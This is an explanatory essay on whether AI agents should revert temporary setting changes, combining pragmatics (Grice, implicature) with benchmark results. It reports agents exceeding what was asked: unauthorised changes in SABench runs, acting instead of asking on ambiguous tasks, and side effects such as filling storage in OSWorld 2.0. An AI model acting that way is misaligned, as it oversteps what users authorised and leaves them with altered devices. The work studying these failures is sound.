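When a request names a purpose but no date, the agent can often undo the change once the task is done. This is easiest when the agent does the task itself. If it takes the screenshot, it can check that the file exists and then switch the display back. If the user takes the screenshot, the agent has to watch for a sign, such as a new image in the screenshots folder.

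The task may also never be completed. Xposition notes that someone can complete an action without achieving its purpose. For example, an agent can turn on dark mode for a screenshot that the user then decides not to take. If the agent reverts the change only after the screenshot is saved, the display will stay dark indefinitely, so the agent should also revert it when the attempt fails or the user gives up.

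When a request names a meeting or a presentation, the calendar may show when that event ends. Di Eugenio's example "Go into the other room to get the urn of coffee" shows why an agent should look there. The listener assumes that the urn is in the other room, because otherwise the instruction would make little sense. Similarly, "Turn off notifications for the presentation" makes sense only if a presentation is coming up, and the calendar is the obvious place to find it. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's reduce-motion scenario, a calendar entry showed when the video editing would end.

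A calendar entry shows only when an event is planned to end. If a presentation is due to finish at 3:00 but runs until 3:20, an agent that follows the calendar will turn notifications back on while the user's screen is still on the projector. Evidence from the event itself is better, so if the slideshow is still running at 3:00, the agent should wait. The calendar is most useful for deciding when to start checking whether the event has ended.

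Without a calendar entry, the agent could go by how long such things usually take, but people often disagree about this. Wenzel and Jatowt (2024), in *Temporal Validity Change Prediction*, studied how long statements such as "I am driving home from work" remain true. They showed 2,996 tweets to pairs of online workers, who chose from a list of time ranges. The two workers disagreed on 1,558 of the tweets (52%), and a third person then voted. Some of these disagreements may have been between neighbouring ranges, such as 5 to 15 minutes and 15 to 45 minutes, and none of the tweets were requests to an agent. Still, the agent should guess from typical length only when it can't observe anything more specific.

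Precautions are harder, because the event they concern may never happen. Dąbkowski and AnderBois explain that someone who puts on a jacket in case it rains aims to avoid a bad consequence of the rain, such as getting wet. Similarly, a user who says "turn my ringer up in case the school calls" wants to avoid missing the call. The call is a poor end condition, since it may not come, and if it does, the school may call again an hour later. The change should last as long as the risk does, which is probably until the child comes home.

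A later message from the user can supply a missing end condition or change an existing one. Wenzel and Jatowt distinguish messages that change the timing explicitly, such as news that an appointment has been postponed, from messages that only imply a change. "There is a massive traffic jam" doesn't mention the drive home, but a reader will expect the drive to take longer. They also distinguish changes to when something happens from changes to how long it lasts.

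Suppose an agent has turned off notifications for a presentation. If the user then writes "The talk has moved to Thursday", the agent should turn notifications back on now and off again on Thursday. If the user writes "They want me to stay for questions", the agent should leave them off for longer, although the user hasn't mentioned notifications and the agent has to connect the message with a request it may have received an hour earlier. A later message can also make a temporary change lasting. If the agent turned on dark mode for a screenshot and the user sees it and writes "actually, leave it dark, I like it", the agent should leave dark mode on permanently.

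## Requests that say nothing about duration

Reduce Motion is an iPhone setting that tones down sliding and zooming effects on the screen. A user who tells an agent to "Enable Reduce Motion" hasn't said how long the change should last. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter treat this as a request for a lasting change, and most people would probably agree. The agent has to infer this from the lack of a stated time limit, and that inference is much more reliable for some settings and situations than for others.

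### Why a missing limit can mean there is none

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, describes talk as largely cooperative, with people trying to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. He calls this the Cooperative Principle and divides it into more specific maxims. The maxim of Quantity tells speakers to give as much information as the exchange requires and, though he is less sure of this part, no more. He compares this to mending a car. If you need four screws, you expect your helper to hand you four, not two or six.

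A listener who assumes the speaker is cooperating can work out things the speaker didn't say. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says they are out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver can conclude that the garage may well be open, because otherwise the reply would be useless. Grice called this *implicature*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* defines as meaning or implying one thing by saying something else.

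Some implicatures depend on what the speaker left out. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew they all did would have said "all". The argument about Reduce Motion has the same form. A cooperative user who wanted the effects back after lunch would have said so, because the agent would need to know that to do the whole job. The user didn't, so they presumably have no time limit in mind.

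Grice wrote his maxims for exchanges of information, but "enable Reduce Motion" is a request. He admits that his version is too narrow and should also cover directing other people's actions. According to the encyclopedia, his strict definition of implicature leaves out commands and anything people convey by *not* saying something, though these resemble implicature in many important ways. His account is therefore a good guide to how the inference might work, but it doesn't prove that people mean their requests this way.

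Even if the inference is sound, "lasting" isn't part of what the words literally mean, so "Enable Reduce Motion, and turn it off again after lunch" isn't a contradiction. Grice says a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding words like these, and that the context can also cancel it without any extra words.

### The user didn't say "permanently" either

The same reasoning seems to work in reverse. A user who wanted to keep Reduce Motion on could have said "permanently". They didn't, so perhaps they don't want to keep it on.

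Linguists call this difficulty the *symmetry problem*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many critics have observed that Grice's reasoning predicts implicatures that don't exist as well as those that do. "Several athletes smoke" is also more informative than "some athletes smoke", but nobody who hears "some" concludes that "several" is false.

Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, starts from the weaker claim that when a speaker leaves something out, the listener can conclude only that the speaker didn't have sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. The listener has to work out why from the situation. "Prayer is permitted here" leaves out both "required" and "optional", which are equally short, but people take it to mean that prayer isn't required. Swanson argues that this is more useful to convey than that prayer isn't optional, which would leave open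 whether it's required or forbidden, so the listener wouldn't know what to do.

Listeners can also choose the other reading when both fit the words equally well. When a nurse tells a patient "You can come in now", the patient understands that they have to come in. The nurse avoids "you have to" because it would sound pushy.

A request to turn on Reduce Motion that doesn't mention duration suggests that the user wants it to stay on, because the setting persists until someone changes it. A user who wants to keep it on doesn't need to say "permanently". But a user who wants it off after lunch has a good reason to say so, because the agent would otherwise have no reason to turn it off. On a shared library computer that resets its settings every night, the same request would suggest a temporary change, because a user who wanted to keep the change would have to ask for that.

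The user may also have left out both because they haven't decided. Grice imagines someone who is asked where a friend lives and answers "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is too vague to help plan a visit, so it implies that the speaker doesn't know the town. Similarly, a user trying Reduce Motion to see whether it helps with their headaches can't say how long they will want it. The agent should leave it on for them too, since they haven't decided when it should be turned off.

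### Whether users know that the setting will stay

A user who thinks Reduce Motion will switch itself off has no reason to mention a time limit. Huang and Cakmak found that people disagree about whether lights and heating will turn off by themselves. Phone settings can cause similar confusion, because on many phones battery-saving mode switches itself off once the phone has charged, while most other settings stay as they are.

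Users also form expectations about the agent. If it undid its changes after the last three tasks, they may expect the same after the fourth and not ask for it. Users whose agent has always left changes in place learn to say when a change should be temporary, so their requests that don't mention duration can be stronger evidence that they want a lasting change. If a developer changed how the agent handles such requests, users' habits would still suit the old version for a while.

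Someone can know that a setting persists without thinking about it when making a request. Most people know that a muted phone stays muted, but they may not remember to mention it while hurrying into a meeting.

### Whether users would mention a limit

Colonna Dahlman (2021), in *The non-saying of what should have been said*, argues that when a speaker openly breaks one of Grice's maxims to convey something, the message depends partly on the speaker not saying what would be normal to say in that context. If so, an omission should mean much less when people wouldn't normally say the thing anyway. For example, few people sitting down in a cinema would say "mute my phone, and unmute it after the film".

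Users even have a reason to leave out an obvious limit, since Grice's maxims also call for brevity. The linguist Laurence Horn tried to capture the tension between saying enough and being brief in two principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as "say as much as you can" and "say no more than you must". Listeners who hear "he entered a house" conclude that it wasn't his own house, because the speaker would have said so. But they take "he broke a finger" to mean his own finger, because that is the usual case and hardly needs saying.

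"Enable Reduce Motion" seems to work like the sentence about the house, because a time limit would be unusual enough to mention. "Mute my phone" in a cinema is more like the sentence about the finger, because the user leaves out the limit when the listener can be expected to supply it.

Critics of Horn's principles point out that the principles don't predict which conclusion people will draw. To infer that someone who says "I broke a finger" means their own finger, you have to know already that people who break a finger usually break one of their own. An agent likewise needs to know how people normally use each setting. People turn on airplane mode for a flight and turn it off when they land, so a request for it probably calls for a temporary change even if it doesn't mention duration. People who ask for larger text more often have a lasting reason.

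*Investigating Mobile Users' Ringer Mode Usage and Attentiveness and Responsiveness to Communication* found that people switch ringer modes mainly to avoid interruptions, to keep the phone from disturbing their surroundings, or to notice important notifications. The first two purposes are often tied to an occasion, such as a meeting or a concert. But in a 2021 poll by the technology site Android Authority, 14.8% of 1,426 readers said they mainly used silent mode. Readers chose whether to take part, so the figure may not be typical of phone owners in general.

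### How much a missing limit tells the agent

The more often people state the time limits they have in mind, the more strongly a missing limit suggests that they want a lasting change. For example, suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests to change a certain setting, 300 from users who want a temporary change and 700 from users who want a lasting one. Suppose also that 95% of the requests for a lasting change, or 665, contain no duration cue.

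If only 20% of users who want a temporary change leave out the cue, they add 60 unqualified requests, for a total of 725. About 8% of these are temporary, so treating an unqualified request as lasting is right about eleven times out of twelve.

If 70% of the users who want a temporary change leave out the cue, they add 210 unqualified requests instead of 60. The total number of unqualified requests is then 875, and an agent that treats them all as lasting misreads 24% of them.

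In general, if a share $t$ of requests are temporary, and a share $u$ of the temporary requests and $v$ of the lasting ones contain no cue, the chance that an unqualified request is temporary is

$$\frac{tu}{tu + (1-t)v}$$

A missing cue is evidence of a lasting wish only if $u$ is smaller than $v$. If both were 95%, the chance would be 30%, as it was before the agent looked at the wording.

The result also depends on how people use the setting. The table keeps $v$ at 95% and compares a setting that people mostly change permanently with one they mostly change for a particular occasion. These numbers are invented too.

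| Temporary requests with no duration cue | Chance that an unqualified request is temporary, if 30% of all requests are | The same chance, if 80% of all requests are |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 46% |
| 70% | 24% | 75% |
| 95% | 30% | 80% |

If 80% of requests are for temporary changes, the agent can't safely assume that an unqualified request is for a lasting one, even when most users state their limits. In the best of these cases, 46% of unqualified requests are still for temporary changes.

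For some settings, as many as 80% of requests could plausibly be temporary, because people repeat temporary requests. Suppose nine people each silence their phone once in a year and leave it silent, while a tenth person silences theirs every week for a meeting. That makes 9 lasting requests and 52 temporary ones, so 85% of the requests are temporary even though nine of the ten people wanted a lasting change. Polling people on which mode they mainly use therefore can't show what they usually mean when they ask an agent to mute the phone.

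Neither Sirdeshmukh and Wetter nor Huang and Cakmak measured how often people leave the limit out of a temporary request to an agent. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter couldn't have measured it with their benchmark, because language models drafted the scenarios and people then revised them. They acknowledge that the scenarios reflect their own perspectives and may not represent what users of other cultures, ages and technical backgrounds expect. The missing rules in Huang and Cakmak's thermostat task suggest that the share could be high, but people in that task were making rules for a thermostat, not requests to an agent. So it's unclear whether the 8% or the 24% is closer to the truth, even for a setting that people mostly change for good.

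### When the agent and the user see different things

According to Grice, a listener needs the words, the Cooperative Principle, the context and some background knowledge to work out an implicature. All of this has to be available to both the speaker and the listener, and both have to know or assume that it is.

That last condition often fails between a user and an agent. For example, a user in a cinema might say "mute my phone" as the lights go down, without adding "until the film ends" because that seems obvious. An agent that can't tell where the phone is can't distinguish this request from one by somebody who prefers a silent phone.

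Earlier messages can supply some of the missing context. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she says "I have to work", meaning that she isn't going. If he had asked what she was doing that day, the same words could have meant that she was going to work. Similarly, "Turn on dark mode" suggests a change for one screenshot after "I need a screenshot for my black slides", but a lasting change after "white screens give me a headache". An agent that reads only the latest message would treat the two requests alike.

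The agent may also see something that the user isn't thinking about. Suppose a user's calendar shows two hours of video editing, and the user asks for Reduce Motion because the effects on their home screen make them queasy. On Grice's account, a speaker implicates something only if they expect the listener to be able to work it out. This user didn't mention the editing and wasn't relying on the calendar, so the request doesn't imply that the setting should be turned off when the editing ends.

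### When the context outweighs the missing words

In the cinema, the agent might find a ticket on the phone for a film that starts in two minutes. That is strong evidence that the user wants the phone muted only temporarily, because the ticket explains why the user is asking now and people rarely want a phone muted for good at that moment. The agent should unmute the phone after the film. Without the ticket or any other sign, it would probably leave the phone muted, and even if its reasoning was sound, the user might miss calls all evening.

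A second case is "turn off the firewall", from a user who is trying to find out why a program can't connect. The request doesn't say how long the firewall should stay off, but turning it off is a test, and the user has no need to keep it off after either result. If the program still can't connect, the firewall probably wasn't the cause. If the program connects, the firewall was blocking it, and the usual remedy is to allow that one program through and turn the firewall back on. The agent should wait until the user has seen whether the program connects before restoring the firewall.

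A request to turn off a firewall can call for a lasting change even if it doesn't mention duration. A user who has just installed a different firewall may ask the agent to turn off the one that came with the computer so that the two don't conflict. Turning the old one back on an hour later could cause the conflict the user was trying to avoid.

How long location sharing should last also depends on context. If a user has just written "I'm nearly at the station" and then asks the agent to share their location with Ana, they probably want Ana to find them, and the sharing should end once they meet. If Ana is their partner and they have been discussing how to keep track of each other on long drives, the user probably wants the sharing to continue.

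Often the context shows less clearly that a change should be temporary. Suppose a user is writing a message in Welsh and asks the agent to turn off autocorrect, which keeps changing the words into English ones. They may want it back for their next English message, or they may have been annoyed by it for years. The Welsh message explains why they asked now, but doesn't show that they want autocorrect off only for this message. The lack of a stated time limit is still some evidence that they want a lasting change, and the agent has much less reason to override it than in the cinema example.

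### Changes that the user never mentioned

A missing time limit suggests that a change should last, but only if the user asked for that change. In the earlier bank-statement example, the agent turned off the browser's pop-up blocker to download the file. The user hadn't asked the agent to turn it back on, but they didn't know the agent would turn it off.

In *Conversational silence reconsidered*, Klieber (2024) distinguishes between saying nothing and saying something while leaving out a particular point. A user who says "Enable Reduce Motion" does the second, since they mention the setting but not how long it should stay on. A user who says "Get me the March statement" also leaves a lot out, but they had no reason to think about pop-ups. On Swanson's account, an omission suggests only that the speaker lacked sufficient reason to say something. Not knowing about the pop-up blocker fully explains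 why this user didn't mention it, so the agent can't conclude that they want it left off.

The reason to turn the blocker back on is that the download is finished. The lack of a stated duration doesn't show that the user wants it back on.

If the agent asks to turn off the blocker so that it can download the statement, and the user says yes, the user has given permission for a step in downloading one file. The user knew about the change and could have set a limit, but had no reason to add "and turn it back on afterwards", because the agent's question had already explained what the change was for.

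Sometimes the user names a result and leaves the choice of settings to the agent. If they say "make the text easier to read", the agent might enlarge the text, and it might first have to unlock a protected settings page. The larger text should stay, because the user asked for readable text and gave no time limit. The agent should lock the settings page again, because the user didn't ask for it to be unlocked and the text will stay large once it's locked.

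## What tests show about agents and temporary requests

Most of the direct evidence on whether agents revert temporary changes comes from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter. Their 205-scenario benchmark tests more broadly whether agents meet needs that users leave unsaid, such as checking for a backup before deleting old files or removing home addresses before sharing a list of children. The findings on temporary changes come from a closer look at runs in which agents got only part of the task right.

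### How the benchmark works

Each scenario is a text file that describes an iPhone and a request from its owner. The file lists three to five apps or settings, with a few actions the agent can take on each. To keep the actions realistic, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter drew on a list of 303 actions from Shortcuts, Apple's tool for automating tasks. The agent names an action without seeing a screen, and a language model (Claude Opus 4.5) simulates the phone, updating the settings and returning the result.

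At the start, the agent knows which actions exist but has to look up the current settings, and it can't ask the user anything. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter ruled out questions because many assistants run in the background, where users don't want interruptions. They suggest measuring separately whether agents know when to ask.

Each scenario also has a list of conditions, typically three to five, about the agent's actions and the state in which it leaves the phone. For example, a certain sound setting might have to be on at the end. Another language model, GPT-5.2, checks the record of the run against the list, and the agent passes only if it meets every condition.

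Of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro did best, passing 48.3% of the scenarios. In the scenarios it failed, it met nearly half of the conditions on average. The weakest model, Gemma 3n E4B, passed 4.9%.

### What agents did with temporary changes

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report three failures that bear on how long a change lasts.

| Failure | How often it occurred | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made no plan to revert the change | 64% of requests that implied a time limit | 10 |
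| The agent didn't restore the baseline | 58% of scenarios with temporary changes | 7 |
| The agent changed a global setting where a scoped tool fitted | 43% of applicable scenarios | 4 |

In their example of the first failure, a user asks for reduced motion for a video editing session, and the calendar shows that the session ends in two hours. Agents turned on Reduce Motion, which affects the whole phone, but didn't arrange for it to be turned off afterward.

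The second failure includes a case in which agents switched off ocean sounds for a user who was reading. They set up other parts of the task correctly, such as a focus mode that holds back interruptions, but the case is included in the 58% because they never turned the sounds back on. If the user plays ocean sounds to concentrate, however, switching them off was itself a mistake, and restoring them after the reading would be too late to help.

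In one example of the third failure, the user with the PDF map needed only the Magnifier, but some agents enlarged the text across the whole phone and others inverted the display's colours. The text-size setting doesn't affect that PDF, so changing it would enlarge the text in the user's other apps and leave the map as hard to read as before.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter count the first two as failures only if the request signals a temporary need with a phrase such as "while I read" or "during this meeting". The 64% therefore doesn't measure how agents handle requests without such a phrase. They also don't report how often agents undo changes that users wanted to keep, so an agent that undid every change would do well on the first two measures.

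Agents missed other unstated needs about as often. In 73% of the scenarios that used AirPlay, Apple's system for playing media on another device, agents changed settings on the iPhone without checking where the media was playing. In one of these scenarios, a user wanted captions for a lecture that was playing through an Apple TV, which has its own caption setting. Unreverted changes may therefore be one result of a more general failure to check the context before changing a setting. Successful agents checked things like the calendar, sound settings and playback device before acting.

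More thinking time made little difference. For six of the models, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter compared the standard version with one that reasons for longer before each step. The pass rate rose by 1.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and fell by 3.4 points for GPT-5, with the other four in between. Each pass rate has a margin of error of about six or seven points, so changes this small could easily be due to chance. The pass rates also cover all 205 scenarios, and the effect on temporary changes alone could differ.

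### How far the numbers can be trusted

The benchmark gives good evidence that the failure exists in models from several companies, but its percentages are much less reliable. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report a pattern only if it appeared in at least three models and at least five scenarios, so one badly written scenario can't explain a reported pattern.

One reason is how Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose the scenarios. A language model drafted each one and tested it on an agent. If the agent passed, the drafting model made the scenario slightly harder, repeating this until the agent failed or the process reached its limit. People then revised the result, and two experts checked that the hidden requirement was fair. Finally, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it, by scoring 70% or less, and at least one met every condition.

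These failure rates probably overstate how often agents forget to revert a change for an ordinary user, because the drafting process aimed to make agents fail and the selection discarded scenarios that every leading model handled correctly. If every leading model handled the same 95 of 100 everyday temporary requests correctly, the selection would discard those 95 and keep scenarios only from the other 5. The selection also discards scenarios that every model failed, which lowers the rate, but probably not enough to cancel the overstatement.

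Sixteen models on 205 scenarios make 3,280 runs, and the failure analysis examined 156 of them, or about 5%. In each of the 156, the agent had met some of the conditions but not all, and could have found the information it needed for the rest. It isn't clear whether the 64% is a share of these 156 runs or of all runs on the relevant scenarios. If it is a share of the 156, it leaves out every run in which the agent did everything right. For example, if 40 out of 100 runs on temporary requests passed and the other 60 partly failed, 64% of those 60 would be about 38 runs, or 38% of all 100.

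Sirdeshmukh and Wetter don't give the counts behind the percentages. The 95% confidence interval for the 64% figure is about 45% to 80% if it means 16 requests out of 25, and about 56% to 71% if it means 96 out of 150. Even these ranges are too narrow, because several models attempted the same scenarios and one confusing scenario could cause many of them to fail.

The 58% and the 64% may also count some of the same runs. An agent that switches off the ocean sounds and finishes without planning to restore them fits both descriptions. So the two figures can't be added together, and they aren't independent measurements of the same problem.

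The simulated phone seems to be a smaller source of error. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 gave identical results for identical actions 93.3% of the time and changed the same set of values 98.6% of the time. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also compared GPT-5.2's grading with human judgments on a random sample and report high agreement. But the benchmark makes reverting a setting easier than it often is on a real device, because it takes a single call, while an agent that works by clicking has to find its way back to the setting. The scores also depend on what an agent did, so they don't distinguish an agent that misread the request from one that understood it but didn't act.

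### Whether agents could schedule the reversal

For the video editing session, the agent had to schedule an action for two hours later. It would be unfair to blame an agent for failing to do this if the simulated phone offered no way to do it.

The list of 303 actions includes one that sets Reduce Motion and others that create an alarm, start a timer, add a reminder or run a saved shortcut. It has no action that waits for a while or runs another action at a chosen time. With these actions alone, an agent could at most set a reminder for the user to turn Reduce Motion off when the session ends. It is unclear whether that would have counted as a plan to revert the change.

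Individual scenarios could have offered more actions, because each file defines its own. In *Implicit Intelligence and Agent‑as‑a-World*, Sirdeshmukh (2025) describes a scenario in which a user says "Mute my phone during my doctor's appointment this afternoon." The agent can schedule Do Not Disturb from 15:00 to 15:45, so the change ends automatically. The difficulty is a nap alarm set for 15:30, which would still ring. The reduce-motion scenario may also have had an action that ended the change automatically, but the paper doesn't print that scenario. Labelbox, where both researchers work, lists no public datasets on its page at Hugging Face, a common site for sharing them.

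Running out of steps doesn't explain the failures. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report on the benchmark's public leaderboard that models averaged between 3.4 and 5.9 steps per scenario, of the 50 allowed.

In the one scenario the paper prints in full, an agent gets top marks while leaving temporary changes behind. A user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of the colleague's AirPods. The phone's sound balance is set well to the right, at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 connected the AirPods, turned on Mono Audio so that each earbud would play the full sound, moved the balance to the centre and resumed the podcast. It met all four conditions.

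None of those conditions covers what happens after the podcast. The request names an occasion, so Mono Audio and the centred balance should both be temporary, as a change "for this screenshot" would be. The user may have moved the balance to the right because they hear less well in one ear. In this scenario, a newly connected device takes on the previous device's sound settings, so changes left in place would still apply when the user went back to their own AirPods.

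GPT-5 couldn't sensibly have restored the old balance before its run ended, because the podcast was still playing and this scenario has no action for scheduling a change. It looked up the old balance before changing it, so it had the value it would have needed. But an overall pass rate that counts this run as a complete success is a poor guide to how well a model handles temporary changes.

### Newer models on the same scenarios

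The models in the paper date from 2025 or earlier. The leaderboard adds some newer ones, bringing the total to 30 entries, with versions that use longer reasoning counted separately. Claude Opus 4.6 with longer reasoning scores highest, at 53.2%, about five points above GPT-5.2-pro. The margins of error are nearly seven points on each side, so the lead is uncertain.

Newer models haven't always done better. Claude Opus 4.7 had a pass rate of 42.4%, about ten points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 with the same standard reasoning. GPT-5.4 had a pass rate of 27.3%, compared with 33.7% for GPT-5.2. The leaderboard gives no separate results for temporary changes, so it doesn't show whether the 64% has fallen.

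Some of its figures also conflict. According to the text on the page, longer reasoning gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a gain of 18.2%, but in the table beside it the pass rate fell from 28.3% to 27.8%. DeepSeek-R1 scores 34.6% on the leaderboard but 22.4% in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's paper. Small differences between scores on the leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

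### Later tests of cleaning up

Several benchmarks score the state an agent leaves a computer in, and some have tested 2026 models. None reports how often agents restore a setting after a temporary request, but a few measure something close to it.

The most closely related test, *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gave agents 12 server tasks, such as repairing a database or setting up a storage system. Eighteen combinations of a model and the software that runs it attempted each task three times. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked afterward, but only 38.9% of the checks on cleanup. All 18 combinations left something behind at least once.

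Only two tasks contain cleanup checks, so the 38.9% pass rate is less general than it looks. One task, about a program that schedules computing jobs, supplied 432 of the 486 checks, and agents passed 44% of them. The other task came from a real incident at a university computing centre, where the rest of the network no longer trusted a rebuilt server. Agents often restored the connection, but in 53 of 54 checks they left behind a marker that flagged the incident as open.

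The agents hadn't created the marker, so it differs from a setting that an agent changes and fails to restore. None of the published task descriptions involves a change that a user wants for a limited time. But the agents stopped once the visible problem was gone, and the same mechanism would explain an agent that turns on dark mode, takes the screenshot and stops without turning it off. Gao and colleagues see this mechanism in most of the failures they studied.

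InfraBench is also one of the few tests that measure whether changes last when they should. Agents passed 80.9% of its durability checks, which include whether a repair survives a restart. If an agent changes a running system without saving the new configuration, the old behaviour returns when the machine restarts, even though nobody chose to undo the change.

Other benchmarks measure changes the user did not authorise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user has authorised, and a program compares them with what the agent did. Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 15.2% of runs contained at least one unauthorised change. For instance, a user asks for a reply to a customer, and the agent also adds a comment to an internal ticket.

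Such a test wouldn't catch unwanted persistence, because the user asked for the change that stays. Applying the same rule to device settings could even penalise an agent for correctly turning dark mode off after the screenshot. The user never mentioned that second change, so the task writer would have to add it to the authorised list.

SABench does let agents ask questions, which Sirdeshmukh and Wetter don't. The instructions told models to ask if a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks they made a change first. An agent that was free to ask how long a change should last might therefore often not do so. (The ambiguity in these tasks was mostly about which email or event the user meant, and models might treat a question of duration differently.)

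*OSWorld 2.0* checks for side effects in some of its desktop tasks. It reports that even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 caused harmful side effects, in one case filling the computer's storage. *LegacyWorld* records the relevant parts of a Windows machine before and after each run and compares the two records, even when the agent gives up or runs out of time. The same method could detect a setting that an agent forgot to revert, if the comparison included that setting and the task specified its correct final value.

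Reverting a change after the agent has finished requires some form of scheduling, which smart-home benchmarks measure. *SimuHome* (2025) includes requests such as turning off the lights in ten minutes, or when the dishwasher finishes. *SMH-Bench* (2026) has 150 tasks that require the agent to set up a rule that runs at a certain time or when something happens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on these, with 70.7%, compared with its 95.3% on simple commands. So even if an agent knows that a change should end in two hours, it may set up the reversal incorrectly. In the examples from both benchmarks, the user states the later action, but with "turn off notifications for an hour", the agent also has to realise that it should turn them back on.

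*SMH-Bench* counts a task as a success only if devices unrelated to the request keep their state. This check catches an agent that dims the wrong lamp, but not one that dims the right lamp for a film and leaves it dim afterward.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent can repair a computer that an agent has already damaged, for instance by misconfiguring part of the system. In each of its 50 scenarios, the agent under test has 15 or 50 steps to repair a machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Because repair is the whole task, an agent could do well on this test yet never revert its own changes without being told to.

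Many benchmarks don't check for changes that an agent should have undone. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a program checks that the records the user asked for exist or have the right values, and the test platform is reset to a saved copy before the next task. An agent could loosen a setting during the task, fail to restore it, and still pass, and the reset would then erase the change.

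## Misreading a request versus failing to act on it

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn off notifications until a call ends, and the next morning they are still off. The agent may have mistaken this for a lasting change, or it may have read the request correctly and gone wrong later. To handle a temporary request, an agent has to do four things:

1. Notice the cue that marks the change as temporary.
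2. Record the baseline before changing the setting.
3. Find out when the end condition is met.
4. Revert the change at that moment, even if it has already finished the task.

A failure at any of these steps can leave notifications off, and the phone looks the same the next morning whichever step failed. An agent that understood "until the call ends" might have failed to record which apps were silent beforehand, and so left them all silent rather than guess. It might have had no way to detect the end of the call, or it might have finished its task during the call without setting anything up to restore notifications later.

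Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's failure rates of 64% and 58% therefore don't measure misreading alone. An agent that made no plan to revert a change, for instance, may have read the request correctly but had no action for scheduling the reversal.

Suppose an agent reads 95% of temporary requests correctly. It records the baseline in 80% of those cases, detects the end condition in 70% of the remaining cases, and reverts the change in 70% of the cases that remain after that. It handles 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 37%, of the requests correctly. It fails on the other 63%, although it misreads only 5%. Perfect reading would raise its success rate only to 39%, while perfect detection of the end condition would raise it to 53%.

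Psychologists call remembering to do something later *prospective memory*. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) borrows four processes from their research: forming an intention, retaining it, starting to act on it and carrying it out. None of these corresponds to recording a setting's original value. Someone who has to take a pill at nine needs to remember only the pill and the time, but an agent that has to restore the audio balance also needs to know what it was before the change.

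### Reading the cue

Language models can distinguish temporary instructions from lasting ones quite well when given that task. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns users' corrections to coding agents into rules for later tasks. If a user who usually wants short answers writes "be detailed this time", the system should keep the stored preference, but it should change it if they write "from now on, be more detailed".

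Zhou and colleagues took 24 behaviours from logs of past corrections and worded each in eight ways, making 192 instructions. Of these, 48 applied only to the current task, and the model correctly stored none of them as lasting rules. It stored 113 of the 120 instructions that should last. The other 24 were unclear about when the behaviour should apply, and the model deferred a decision on all of them.

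All seven errors were failures to store a lasting instruction. An agent that leaves dark mode on after a screenshot makes the opposite mistake of treating a temporary change as lasting. If models generally read temporary wording as lasting, some of those 48 instructions should have been stored as rules.

But the system stores nothing when it is unsure, which protects it against that mistake. Doing nothing has the opposite effect with a device setting, because the change stays in place. Sorting was also the model's only task, whereas an agent working on a device has to notice the cue while doing something else. And "be detailed this time" limits an instruction but leaves no setting to restore. The test therefore suggests that models can recognize such cues, but it doesn't show how often agents do so during ordinary work.

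GPT-5.6 Luna correctly identified whether an instruction should last, where it applied and what should trigger it in 173 of the 192 cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 160.

### Recording the baseline

Even when an agent recognizes that a change is temporary, it still has to keep the new value from replacing the old one. *LifeFuse-Mem* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a standing rule to ask before taking outside actions. During one debugging session, the user tells it to skip the questions because everything runs in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). The agent should start asking again after the session, but the temporary instruction may have replaced the rule in its memory.

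Zhao and colleagues built 1,000 test cases, each giving a model some lasting facts and then temporary ones that contradicted them. They measured how often a model gave the temporary value for a lasting fact it had answered correctly before the contradiction. With an existing memory method, Qwen3-4B did this for 42% of these facts and SmolLM3-3B for 40%. The researchers' own method, which reserves part of the memory for lasting facts, lowered these rates to 36% and 31%.

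Zhao and colleagues labelled the facts as temporary or lasting in the training data and told the system which kind each test question concerned, so their experiment doesn't test how well models read cues. When they removed the training signal based on those labels, the rate rose back to about 41% for both models. Separating the two kinds of information therefore helped only when the model had learned to tell them apart.

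The exact rates deserve little weight because the models answered only about 20% of the questions on lasting facts correctly overall, roughly what guessing among five options would give. The models also kept the facts in a small internal memory, whereas an agent that changes a setting can write down the old value.

A written copy is much safer than a reconstruction, as Wang and Qi (2026) found in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* for changes to an agent's own instructions. They tested an airline customer-service agent with simulated customers. After an automated system revised the agent's instructions, they restored the saved original, and the agent got the same result as before on 95% of the test tasks. Two runs of an unchanged agent also agreed on 95%, so the saved copy restored the old behaviour as fully as the test could measure.

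Wang and Qi then had a model write new instructions to undo the revision without seeing the original. Its three attempts matched the old behaviour on 75%, 83% and 90% of the tasks, compared with 98% for two runs of the unchanged agent. The size of the gap is uncertain because the saved copy was tested on different tasks and the three attempts were close rewrites of one another.

An agent that has lost the baseline for dark mode might well guess it correctly, because dark mode has only two or three possible values, whereas instructions can be worded in countless ways. The finding is more relevant to settings with many possible values, such as a list of which of 60 apps may send notifications. An agent that rebuilds such a list without a copy could easily get a few apps wrong, and the user might not notice for weeks.

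### Knowing when the end condition is met

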